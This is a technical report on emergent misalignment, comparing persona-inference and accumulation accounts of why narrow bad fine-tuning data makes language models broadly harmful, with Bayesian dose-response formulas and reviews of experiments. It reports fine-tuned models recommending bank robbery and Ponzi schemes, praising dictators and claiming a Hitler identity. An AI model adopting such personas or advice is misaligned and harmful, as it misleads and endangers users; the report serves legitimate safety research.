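# Dose-response curves in narrow fine-tuning: what persona inference and the accumulation of narrow behaviors predict

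## Two explanations of why narrow training changes broad behavior

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears in a language model after training on a narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained to write insecure software may praise dictators or recommend crimes when a user asks about something unrelated. One explanation is that the bad examples serve as evidence that the assistant has a bad character, which would affect its behavior on every topic. Another is that training strengthens many separate behaviors, each of which also appears in situations that resemble the training data. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by varying the amount of bad data and plotting how the misbehavior grows.

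### Fine-tuning and the insecure-code result

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller data set, often a few thousand requests paired with answers. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should respond to requests unlike those in the data set.

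Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data from Betley's team as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general, since the selected questions show the effect at its most visible.

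According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model. Training on secure code, or on insecure code requested as teaching material, did not produce the effect.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it beyond programming. They generated wrong advice in response to 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any one of these data sets made it broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code had. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

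All of these rates depend on how misalignment is measured and which model is trained, so points from different papers do not belong on one curve. Usually, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf, following Betley's team, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge. When Nadaf trained the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, only 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

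### Persona inference

A persona, or character, is a model's representation of a kind of speaker whose traits predict what they say across topics. In the persona inference account, training examples act as evidence about which character the assistant is. The account takes its vocabulary from Bayesian statistics.

Suppose a customer wants to judge whether a market trader is honest. Before buying anything, the customer thinks that one trader in a hundred is a cheat, so the prior probability that this trader is a cheat is 1%. The trader then hands back too little change, which an honest trader does in 5% of sales and a cheat does in 50%. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of what happened under each hypothesis. The customer's updated probability that the trader is a cheat is the posterior.

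The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. By Bayes' rule, posterior odds equal prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (University of Dundee, *5.6 Updating odds*). Here the prior odds of cheat to honest are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition (LessWrong, *log odds*), so each short-changing raises the log-odds by the same amount, about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

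| Times short-changed | Odds, cheat to honest | Log-odds (nats) | Probability of a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 4.6 | 99% |

Each short-changing raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability rises unevenly. Most of the change in the customer's opinion happens between the first short-changing and the third, and the fourth adds little.

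Correct change is evidence of honesty. A cheat gives it in 50% of sales and an honest trader in 95%, so each correct sale subtracts about 0.64 nats from the log-odds that the trader is a cheat, and it takes between three and four of them to cancel one short-changing. A remark about the weather, equally likely from either kind of trader, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. The calculation also assumes that the trader's acts are independent given his character. If a broken till causes him to give the wrong change four times, the errors share a cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

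Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply this scheme to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. They argue that pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, because predicting human text well requires modeling the people who wrote it and the characters who appear in it. In their account, each later training episode, a request with its answer, raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who would not. The result is a posterior distribution, so the wording of a prompt, or chance, can bring out different characters on different occasions. To predict what the system will do, they recommend asking what the Assistant, the character who speaks in the dialogue, would do.

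Insecure code then has an easy interpretation. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's program is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on such code shifts weight toward characters of that kind, and they misbehave on other subjects too. The reasoning also covers cases with no harm in them. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and afterwards stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Bird names and the number of states have little in common as tasks, but a person who uses the old names probably lived when there were 38. (A skeptic can answer that the two also occur in the same old books, so that a model might link them with no person in between.)

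Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything the system does. They accept that post-training also teaches new abilities, such as the syntax for operating software tools, which no character in the pre-training text could have known. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, that the model always stays in character, or that it simulates the character well. If the persona can vary with context, the account is harder to test, because a model that behaves badly near its training data and well elsewhere could still have learned about a character that comes out only in certain settings.

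Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of character from that of content. They instructed a model to be evil and had it answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Two open models became strongly misaligned when fine-tuned on these answers, but showed almost no misalignment when fine-tuned on answers that were merely incorrect. Su and colleagues conclude that models learn a disposition from the training rather than a set of errors. But the evil answers are full of openly malicious sentences, which a model could learn one behavior at a time, so the comparison does not rule out the accumulation of narrow behaviors.

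### Accumulation

In the accumulation account, training strengthens separate behaviors one by one, and broad changes come from overlap between them. This explanation doesn't require a character. Nadaf, who compared the two accounts in July 2026, describes the broad changes as a by-product of optimization, because the adjustments that serve the narrow task partly affect internal directions (patterns of activity across many of the model's units) that also govern unrelated behavior. For example, the weights that make a model leave a safety check out of a program might also influence its advice on rewiring a lamp. Training that makes the programming worse would then make the advice slightly worse too.

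In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) state the overlap idea in a testable form. They hypothesize that training prompts and unrelated test prompts already share part of their internal representation before fine-tuning, and that the more they overlap, the more of what the model learns about answering training prompts carries over to test prompts. They compared activations, the model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, before and after narrow fine-tuning. Training and test prompts had shifted in similar directions, and test prompts with more initial overlap had shifted more similarly, at least when measured at the last token of the prompt. The accumulation explanation requires this correlation, but the correlation alone does not show that overlap caused the similar shifts.

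In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona account on similar grounds. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the center tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data set, using the best layer of each model. Models that were simply instructed to be evil showed almost no such pattern on average, so Li and colleagues infer that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona.

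The fading with distance is solid evidence that the training data have a local effect. The inference about personas is weaker. Correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so their near-zero average does not show that the individual models lack a pattern. Marks and colleagues also allow the posterior over personas to depend on context, in which case its effects could fade with distance too.

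Nadaf lists three questions on which inference and accumulation make different predictions: whether the link between narrow and broad behavior exists before fine-tuning starts, whether broad misalignment still forms when one set of internal directions is blocked, and whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains strengthens or dilutes the effect. Nadaf's experiments, all on one model with 14 billion parameters, support inference. They also leave much for accumulation to explain, because most of the shift Nadaf measured on unrelated questions also occurred under harmless fine-tuning. Both processes may well operate in the same model at once.

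A third possibility is shared-direction learning, in which training moves one internal direction that governs many behaviors, without any inference about a speaker. Wang and colleagues found a candidate in GPT-4o, a feature they labeled a "toxic persona". They could produce misalignment in the original model by adding this feature and suppress it in the fine-tuned models by subtracting it.

### Dose and response

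In this report, the dose, a term borrowed from pharmacology, is the amount of bad training data, and the dose-response curve plots the rate of broad misbehavior against it. The dose can be a number of examples or a fraction of the data set, and the choice matters.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of bad examples. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on up to 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the full set produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on 1% of the examples (59) produced little misalignment, but 5% (295) produced about as much as the full set, even when they drew the examples at random. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examines the fraction of bad examples instead, and reports that GPT-4o became markedly less safe once 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect and the other 90%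 was correct. If training examples are evidence about the speaker, then 295 bad answers alone should suggest a worse speaker than 295 bad answers among 2,655 good ones, because the good answers count in the speaker's favor.

Both accounts predict that narrow training will cause some broad change, so one more demonstration of emergent misalignment would do little to distinguish them. Curve shape looks like a promising test because the accounts may differ on how the change grows. If examples act as evidence, the trader's table suggests a slow start while the prior dominates, a steep middle, and a plateau once the posterior nears certainty. If each example strengthens a few behaviors slightly, a steadier rise seems more natural. However, a sudden jump could also occur with no character involved, if the optimizer finds a general solution easier to reach than a narrow one.

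The jump that Paulo and colleagues found between 59 and 295 examples resembles the steep middle of the table, but their training setup suggests a more mundane explanation. At 16 examples per update, 59 examples give the model about four updates, all within a ten-update warm-up during which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, is still rising. Any explanation would predict no misbehavior from a model that has changed so little. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to hold the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% hardly any. Examples therefore differ in influence, and a count of distinct examples omits how often the model trains on each. The effect of repetition also fits poorly with a literal Bayesian reading, since an ideal reasoner learns nothing from seeing the same 59 examples again.

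More recent work suggests that such curves may have a stable shape. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice while varying the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of passes. They plotted the rate of bad answers on the training topic against the rate on another topic, using a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. For each of 14 pairs of topics, the points from all five models fell near a single straight line, which accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, accounting for a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice.

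Their plots have no dose on either axis. The amount of training data affects how thoroughly a model learns the narrow behavior, which in turn predicts the broad behavior. A threshold in the overall dose-response curve could therefore arise at either stage. If it arises at the first, it may reflect only how quickly a model learns to give bad medical advice.

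## The curve predicted by a choice between two characters

Persona inference predicts a definite curve only after we specify which characters are possible and how strongly each training example favors one over another. The simplest version has two characters, a good assistant and a bad one, and gives every bad example the same weight. The numbers in the calculations are illustrative, not measured, but the formulas hold for any values.

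### The logistic curve

Let L₀ stand for the log-odds of the bad character before fine-tuning. It is negative, because after post-training the assistant is much more likely to be good than bad. Let d stand for the evidence per bad example, the natural logarithm of how much likelier the example is under the bad character than under the good one. Evidence adds up as it did for the market trader, so after n bad examples the log-odds are L₀ + nd. Converting them back to a probability gives

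P(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L₀ + nd))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, passes through 50% and levels off near 100%.

The threshold, n*, is the dose at which the two characters are equally probable. Equal probabilities mean log-odds of zero, so L₀ + nd = 0 and

n* = −L₀/d.

The transition width is the range of doses over which the probability rises from 10% to 90%. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.197, and 90% to +2.197, so the log-odds must rise by 4.39 nats, which takes 4.39/d examples.

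Suppose the prior odds of the bad character are 1 to 10,000, so that L₀ is −9.21, and each bad example adds d = 0.05 nats of evidence for it. Each example is then about 5% more likely to come from the bad character than from the good one. The threshold is 9.21/0.05, or 184 examples. The probability of the bad character reaches 10% at 140 examples and 90% at 228. The table compares this case with a more common and a rarer bad character, keeping d at 0.05.

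| Prior odds, bad to good | L₀ (nats) | Dose for 10% | Threshold | Dose for 90% | 90% dose divided by 10% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | −4.6 | 48 | 92 | 136 | 2.8 |
| 1 to 10,000 | −9.2 | 140 | 184 | 228 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 232 | 276 | 320 | 1.4 |

A rarer character has a later threshold but the same width of 88 examples, so the rise looks sharper relative to the dose at which it happens. The width divided by the threshold is 4.39/|L₀|, which doesn't depend on d, so weaker evidence stretches the whole curve along the dose axis without changing its proportions.

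Researchers can test the two-character model by comparing the prior implied by a measured curve with the language model's behavior before fine-tuning. If R is the 90% dose divided by the 10% dose, then |L₀| = 2.197 × (R + 1)/(R − 1). For example, if misbehavior rose from 10% to 90% of its maximum between 100 and 1,000 examples, R would be 10 and the implied prior probability of the bad character would be about 6%. A language model with that prior should act as the bad character in roughly one answer in sixteen before any fine-tuning. If it almost never does, the two-character model with constant evidence is wrong, even though the curve is S-shaped. A gradual rise from a very low starting rate therefore fits this version less well than a steep rise does.

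Well below the threshold, the probability grows exponentially, doubling about every 14 training examples in the worked case. It is 0.01% at the start, 0.12% after 50 examples and 1.5% after 100. A researcher who judges a few hundred sampled answers would see almost nothing for the first 100 training examples and then a sudden onset. Tracking the log-probability of bad answers might show steady growth from the beginning.

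In a post on the forum LessWrong, Elliott describes the prior as influenced by how often each kind of character appears in pre-training, and discusses lowering the bad character's prior by removing text about evil AIs and adding text about good ones. The threshold formula suggests that this gives limited protection, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the prior. At 0.05 nats of evidence per example, making the bad character a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, raises the threshold by only 92 examples. In a reply to Elliott's post, a member of a team that tested such pre-training reports that it did not reduce emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky advice. The formula predicts this result for a large dose, since 6,000 examples supply 300 nats, far more than any plausible change in the prior would offset. The same result would be expected if the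 prior played no role, so a fair test needs doses near the threshold.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, observed the predicted kind of jump in small models. They pre-trained the models on text from five artificial sources, each a simple statistical process, and then fine-tuned them on text from only one. They estimated the prior probability each model gave each source by fitting a Bayesian formula to the way it continued prompts. As the amount of fine-tuning data increased, the prior shifted abruptly to the source used in fine-tuning, and larger models needed more data before this shift occurred. The result supports the idea that fine-tuning can reweight things a model already represents. It also shows that this reweighting, with its threshold, can happen without characters to infer, since the sources had no traits.

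### Contradicting and neutral examples

Most real data sets mix bad answers with good ones. A good answer is less likely under the bad character than under the good one, so it lowers the log-odds of the bad character. Suppose each good answer lowers them by 0.02 nats. This is less than a bad answer raises them, because a malicious assistant would still answer many requests properly, while a good assistant would rarely sabotage one.

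In a data set of N examples, let f be the fraction that are bad. The bad examples add 0.05fN nats and the good ones subtract 0.02(1 − f)N, so the log-odds come to

L₀ + N(0.07f − 0.02).

Setting this to zero gives the critical fraction, the share of bad data at which the two characters are equally probable:

f* = (0.02 + |L₀|/N)/0.07.

The coefficient 0.07 is the effect of replacing a good example with a bad one, which adds the bad example's 0.05 nats and removes the good example's deduction of 0.02. The width of the transition, as a fraction of the data set, is 4.39/(0.07N). With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the formulas give the following values.

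| Size of data set | Critical fraction | Transition width (fraction) | Bad examples at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 303 |
| 6,000 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1,846 |
| 60,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 17,274 |

As the data set grows, the curve over fractions moves left and becomes much steeper. It moves left because the examples together must overcome a fixed prior, so each needs to contribute less when there are more of them. It steepens because the transition always takes about 63 swaps, which is about 10% of a data set of 600 examples and 1% of one of 6,000. In the limit, the prior has no effect and the critical fraction approaches 0.02/0.07, or about 0.286.

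Adding more data of the same mixture should therefore have opposite effects above and below a bad-data fraction of 0.286. At 35% bad data, the bad character has a probability of 0.15% after 600 examples and is almost certain after 6,000. At 25%, each additional batch makes the bad character less likely. An experiment that varies the fraction at a single data-set size would miss both this reversal and the steepening of the curve, so testing the prediction requires at least two sizes.

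The formula also lets us use an observed critical fraction to estimate how much evidence an incorrect answer provides relative to a correct one. GPT-4o became markedly less safe with 10% incorrect data. If we read that 10% as a critical fraction, an incorrect answer outweighs at least nine correct ones. That seems plausible for deliberately harmful advice, but less so for ordinary mistakes, which good assistants also make.

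Neutral examples are equally likely under both characters, so they don't change the log-odds. In the worked case, 300 bad examples give the bad character a probability of 99.7%, whether they come with 300 neutral examples or 30,000. The bad fraction would be 50% in the first data set and 1% in the second, so a plot against the fraction would make the model seem far more sensitive to bad examples when there is more neutral data. A plot against the number of bad examples would show the same curve however much neutral data was added.

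It is hard to know whether an example is neutral. A correct answer to a geography question might be equally likely from either character, or it might count slightly in favor of the good one. At 0.002 nats each, 3,000 seemingly neutral examples would subtract 6 nats, enough to cancel 120 bad ones. A protective effect from filler data therefore doesn't refute persona inference unless the filler is uninformative. One can check this by prompting the original model to play each character and comparing the probabilities it gives the filler answers in the two roles.

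Adding neutral examples also changes the training itself. If the number of passes stays constant, the model receives more updates and the learning rate follows a different schedule. If the number of updates stays constant instead, the model sees each bad example less often. Neither comparison perfectly isolates the effect of the evidence, which is a reason to run both.

### Order and undoing

The final log-odds are a sum over the training examples, so they don't depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a model trains on 300 bad examples and 300 good ones that contradict them. If the bad examples come first, the probability of the bad character climbs to 99.7% and then falls. If the good examples come first, its already low probability falls further and then rises. Both runs, and a run on the shuffled data, end at log-odds of −0.21, a probability of about 45%.

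*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) shows why the prediction that order doesn't matter is so central. A Bayesian reasoner who treats the examples as independent given some hidden cause multiplies their probabilities under each possible cause, so their order doesn't affect the result. Conversely, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any predictor that ignores order behaves as if it were inferring a hidden cause.

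Language models don't have the property exactly. Falck and colleagues found violations of a related requirement when they placed examples in the prompts of several models, including GPT-4. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out an exact posterior, but argue that the size of the departure from Bayesian predictions is what matters. They prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples can only bring them closer, on average, to a Bayesian reference that ignores order. The equivalent for fine-tuning would be to train several copies on different shuffles and compare how much the copies differ with how much the evidence should shift their predictions. A difference of a few percentage points would mean the Bayesian account is imperfect, while a different winning character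 for each order would refute it.

The evidence from training is less favorable to order independence. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), one schedule increased the amount of misaligned data during pre-training and another decreased it. At the end of pre-training, the model that had seen most of its misaligned data early behaved better, so recent data had the larger influence. After fine-tuning, that model behaved worse than the other. It resembled a model that had seen a high level of misaligned data throughout, while the other resembled one that had seen a low level throughout. A posterior that ignores order would predict neither the initial difference nor its reversal. On one measure, though, fine-tuning suppressed misaligned output about equally under every schedule, so the lasting effect of early data depends on the measure used.

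Order effects don't show that models lack personas. An optimizer that takes larger steps early in training gives early examples more weight, whatever the model is learning. *Fresh in memory* (2025) also reports that a simple linear readout of a model's activations can recover how recently training covered a piece of information. A theory of persona inference could include the assumption that the assistant's character may change over time, so recent examples should count for more. That would explain recency effects but not the lasting influence of early data.

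The formula also predicts how many contradicting examples it takes to reverse a conclusion. These examples must bring the log-odds back to zero, where the two characters are equally probable. After 250 bad examples, the log-odds are +3.3 and the bad character has a probability of 96%. After 600, the log-odds are +20.8 and the probability is indistinguishable from 100%. Judged answers would hardly differ between the two models, but the first needs 165 contradicting examples to return to the threshold and the second needs 1,040. Each additional bad example increases the number needed by two and a half, even long after the response curve has gone flat.

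*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports a result of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, phrased as answers about the speaker, until the model identified itself as Hitler and gave less aligned answers to unrelated questions. They then put ordinary AI-assistant answers in the prompt as counter-evidence. After two passes through the facts, the model claimed the identity 71% of the time, and the counter-evidence closed 68% of the gap in alignment. After five passes, the model claimed the identity 99% of the time, and the counter-evidence closed only 14% of the gap. In log-odds, these identity rates are 0.9 and 4.6, so the margin grew about fivefold while the rate itself rose by less than half.

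The margin grew as predicted, but not for the predicted reason, because the later passes repeated the same 90 facts and added no new evidence. Any sufficiently large change to the weights might also be hard for a prompt to reverse, whether or not a posterior is involved. A cleaner experiment would add new facts instead of repeating old ones, and would measure how many counter-examples the model needs to reach 50% at each dose.

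*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated bad and good training phases and found that realignment depended heavily on the data set. The answers in its safe financial data were much longer than those in the original data. Longer answers may carry more evidence, so a count of examples doesn't always measure how much the good and bad data each contributed.

### When the premises fail

The curve assumes that the examples are independent given the character, that each bad example supplies the same evidence, that one speaker produced all the data, and that behavior follows the posterior. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and each changes the curve in a recognizable way when it fails.

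Answers in a fine-tuning set are often not independent, because one generator wrote them from one instruction and they repeat the same tricks. If ten answers built on one template carry as much information as one independent answer, the threshold in the worked case rises from 184 examples to 1,842 and the width grows by the same factor, but the curve keeps its shape on a logarithmic axis. The effect is worse if the shared cause limits the total evidence. Suppose the examples can never supply more than 8 nats, however many there are, because beyond that point they only confirm that the same prankster wrote them all. With prior log-odds of −9.2, the log-odds would stop at −1.2 and the probability of the bad character would level off at 23%. More examples of the same kind would not raise it further, though a second, unrelated kind of bad example might.

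The assumed value of d already includes a large reduction in the evidence from each example. Suppose a good assistant gave dangerous advice in one answer in a thousand and a bad one did so in half its answers. Each dangerous answer would then provide 6.2 nats of evidence for the bad assistant, and two would overcome prior odds of 1 to 10,000. If fine-tuning takes dozens or hundreds of examples to change a model's behavior, then either the examples are far from independent or each training step absorbs only a small part of the evidence. For examples in prompts, Arora and colleagues account for such a gap by multiplying the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient. In fine-tuning, the equivalent coefficient would depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes, so a threshold of 184 examples in one training setup is a poor guide to the threshold in another.

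Paulo and colleagues found that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower a language model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples they removed. The increase is harder for the two-character model to explain, because removing examples that favor the bad character should never raise the rate. Under that model, the removed examples must have been evidence against the bad character, despite their label. The most influential examples also differed between language models, so the evidence an example provides depends on the language model as well as the text.

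Variation among examples blurs the average curve more than it blurs any single run. If the evidence per example averages 0.05 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total after 184 examples varies between random samples by about 2.7 nats, or the evidence from 54 average examples. Each run could still have a transition 88 examples wide, but the transitions would occur at different doses, so the transition in the average over many runs would be roughly 165 examples wide. Publishing only averages can therefore make a set of fairly sharp curves look like a gradual one.

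Evidence can also grow more slowly than the number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) needed this correction in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* to describe how models respond to examples in a prompt. They took it from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). The correction is based on the observation that a model's remaining prediction error on the next example falls in proportion to 1/n^α, where n is the number of examples already seen. Each example's contribution to the evidence shrinks at the same rate, so the total is proportional to n^(1−α) rather than n. The log-odds become L₀ + γn^(1−α), where γ is a constant, and the threshold becomes (|L₀|/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

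With α = 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the dose. If γ is set to keep the threshold at 184 examples, the probability reaches 10% at 107 examples and 90% at 283, so the transition is twice as wide and has a longer upper tail. The threshold also rises faster as the bad character becomes rarer, since doubling |L₀| now quadruples it instead of doubling it. A gradual response curve no longer implies that the bad character was common under the prior, because a strong discount also stretches the curve, and its shape alone may not be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

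The correction can also overturn the predictions about order and neutral examples. If the discount depends on an example's position, earlier examples get more weight, so order matters. Bigelow and colleagues apply the discount to the evidence as a whole, according to the total number of examples. Every example in their main experiments pointed the same way, so they didn't need to say whether neutral ones count toward that total. If neutral examples do count, then in the square-root case, adding 900 of them to 300 bad examples cuts the bad character's probability from 93% to about 3%. An experiment in which neutral data dilute the effect would then be compatible with inference. Anyone testing the account therefore has to choose the form of the discount before seeing the result.

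A model may attribute the training data to more than one character, or to one character whose mood varies. Berczi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on Hitler facts marked with a formatting tag and ordinary answers without the tag. With the tag, the model claimed to be Hitler 60% of the time. Tagged counter-evidence reduced this rate to 0%, but untagged counter-evidence raised it to 72%. They conclude that the model keeps separate posteriors for tagged and untagged conversations.

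If the contexts are fully separate, the dose-response curve rises on prompts that resemble the bad data and stays flat on the rest, which is conditional misalignment. If they are partly separate, the curve for each topic depends on how much of the evidence carries over to it. If only a quarter carries over to a distant topic, the threshold there is 737 examples instead of 184, and the width is also four times as large. At any dose between the two thresholds, the model would behave badly on prompts close to the training data and well on distant ones. Accumulation predicts much the same gradient, based on how much the prompts overlap with the training data.

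The simplest assumption is that the model gives each answer as one of the two characters, chosen with its posterior probability. The rate of bad answers is then the good character's rate plus P(n) times the difference between the two characters' rates, where P(n) is the posterior probability of the bad character after n examples. If the bad character gives a harmful answer to only 40% of the test questions and the good one to none, the curve levels off at 40% and reaches 20% at the threshold, where P(n) is one half. A model that always acted as the more probable character would jump from the good character's rate to the bad character's rate at the threshold, however weak the evidence per example. Both rules give the same threshold, so it is a safer quantity to compare than the width of the transition.

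Under the first rule, a single probability drives behavior on every topic, so the rate of bad answers on one topic should be a straight-line function of the rate on another, in ordinary percentages. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted straight lines on the probit scale instead, and for unsafe advice the slopes were often well below 1. When they trained on advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, the slope was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of the five models and 0.16 for the fifth. For sycophancy, in runs that trained only three layers of the model at a time, the rates on the two topics were roughly equal throughout.

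The sycophancy result fits easily with a single posterior governing everything. The unsafe-advice result fits better with a different link, in which training pushes the model along a hidden scale and each question has its own threshold on that scale. If the thresholds are normally distributed and more spread out on unfamiliar topics, the rates fall on a probit line with a slope below 1. The hidden scale could equally be the log-odds of a bad character or the strength of one internal direction. If each answer comes from one of two characters, every question should reach half of its own maximum at the same dose, but if each question has its own threshold, that dose should differ between questions.

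## How the curve changes when more characters are possible

The two-character model has a threshold partly because it allows no character between a good assistant and a bad one. But the text that language models learn from includes careless doctors, salesmen who lie about a single product, and forums where every message has a different author. Adding these possibilities to the model changes the shape of the dose-response curve, sometimes making it a straight line, even though the learner still applies Bayes' rule to the same examples.

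### Speakers who are bad some of the time

Suppose the assistant is a single speaker who gives bad answers at a fixed but unknown rate. The learner then has to estimate a rate instead of choosing between two types. Statisticians often describe prior beliefs about a rate with a Beta distribution, whose parameters, a and b, work like imagined earlier observations of a bad answers and b good ones. After k bad answers and m good ones in the training data, the expected rate is

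(a + k) / (a + b + k + m).

With a = 1 and b = 99, the learner's initial estimate is 1% bad answers, and this prior carries as much weight as 100 examples. As real examples accumulate, the prior matters less, and the estimate converges on the fraction of bad answers in the data. The table compares the expected rate of bad answers for this speaker, whose rate is unknown, with the probability of the bad character for the earlier pair of characters, whose prior odds were 1 to 10,000.

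| Bad fraction of the data | Two characters, 600 examples | Two characters, 6,000 examples | Unknown rate, 600 examples | Unknown rate, 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 25% |
| 35% | 0.2% | 100% | 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 100% | 43% | 49% |

If the character's rate of misbehavior is unknown, the curve has no threshold. Misbehavior is proportional to the fraction of bad training data, apart from a small correction for the prior. More data makes the two-character curve sharper, but it moves the unknown-rate curve closer to the diagonal, where the rate of misbehavior equals the bad fraction.

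If every training example is bad, the expected rate of bad answers reaches 10% after 10 examples, 50% after 98 and 90% after 890. The curve is steepest at the first example. Its shape would imply a prior of about 10% under the two-character formula, although the model started with only 1% bad answers. A curve that doesn't fit the two-character model therefore doesn't necessarily rule out persona inference.

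The curve is also a straight line if the learner treats each conversation as having a new speaker. This is a natural assumption because fine-tuning examples are usually separate conversations, and nothing in them shows that one person wrote all the answers. The learner estimates what share of speakers are bad. If bad speakers give a bad answer half the time and good speakers do so once in a thousand answers, a data set with 10% bad answers implies that about 20% of speakers are bad. The estimated share rises linearly with the percentage of bad answers and reaches 100% when half the answers are bad. If bad speakers also answer 40% of unrelated questions harmfully, a data set with 10% bad answers would produce about 8% broad misbehavior.

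Longer conversations can distinguish a population of speakers from one erratic speaker, which the dose-response curve can't do. If a model that has learned from data with 10% bad answers represents one erratic speaker, a bad answer early in a conversation leaves the chance of another at about 10%. If it represents a population, the first bad answer almost certainly came from a bad speaker, so the chance of another rises to about 50%. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. Experiments that judge only one answer per conversation can't measure that coherence.

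### Characters who are bad in some places

Suppose two characters give equally bad medical advice, but one is bad everywhere and the other is bad only in medicine. Before training, the odds of "bad everywhere" to "bad only in medicine" are 1 to 4. Every bad medical answer is equally likely under both, so the odds are still 1 to 4 after 60 examples or 6,000. Once the data have ruled out a good assistant, the model gives bad medical advice at close to its maximum rate. Broad misbehavior levels off at 20%, assuming the character who is bad everywhere always misbehaves.

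The height of this plateau therefore depends on the prior odds between the two bad characters, and more data of the same kind cannot change it. The plateau of about 45% that Paulo and colleagues observed would correspond to prior odds of roughly 45 to 55. But a plateau can have other causes. If the examples share a cause that limits how much evidence they provide in total, the misbehavior rate should level off early in medicine as well. If the bad character behaves well on many questions, adding bad answers on another subject should do little to raise the plateau. If the plateau arises because the data fit both characters equally well, adding those answers should raise it, because bad legal advice is evidence against a character who is bad only in medicine. Nadaf found such an increase after spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains.

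Good answers outside medicine would instead break the tie in favor of the character that is bad only in medicine. Suppose "bad only in medicine" starts 5 nats behind "bad everywhere", and each good answer in ordinary chat counts 0.02 nats against "bad everywhere". The two characters are then equally likely after 250 such answers. After 500, the narrow character is 5 nats ahead, and the probability of "bad everywhere" has fallen from 99.3% to 0.7%. In the two-character model with 600 bad medical examples, it took 1,040 good answers to return to the threshold. Here, about a quarter as many are enough to halve broad misbehavior, while bad medical advice remains common throughout. This is conditional misalignment, which experiments with mixed data have also found.

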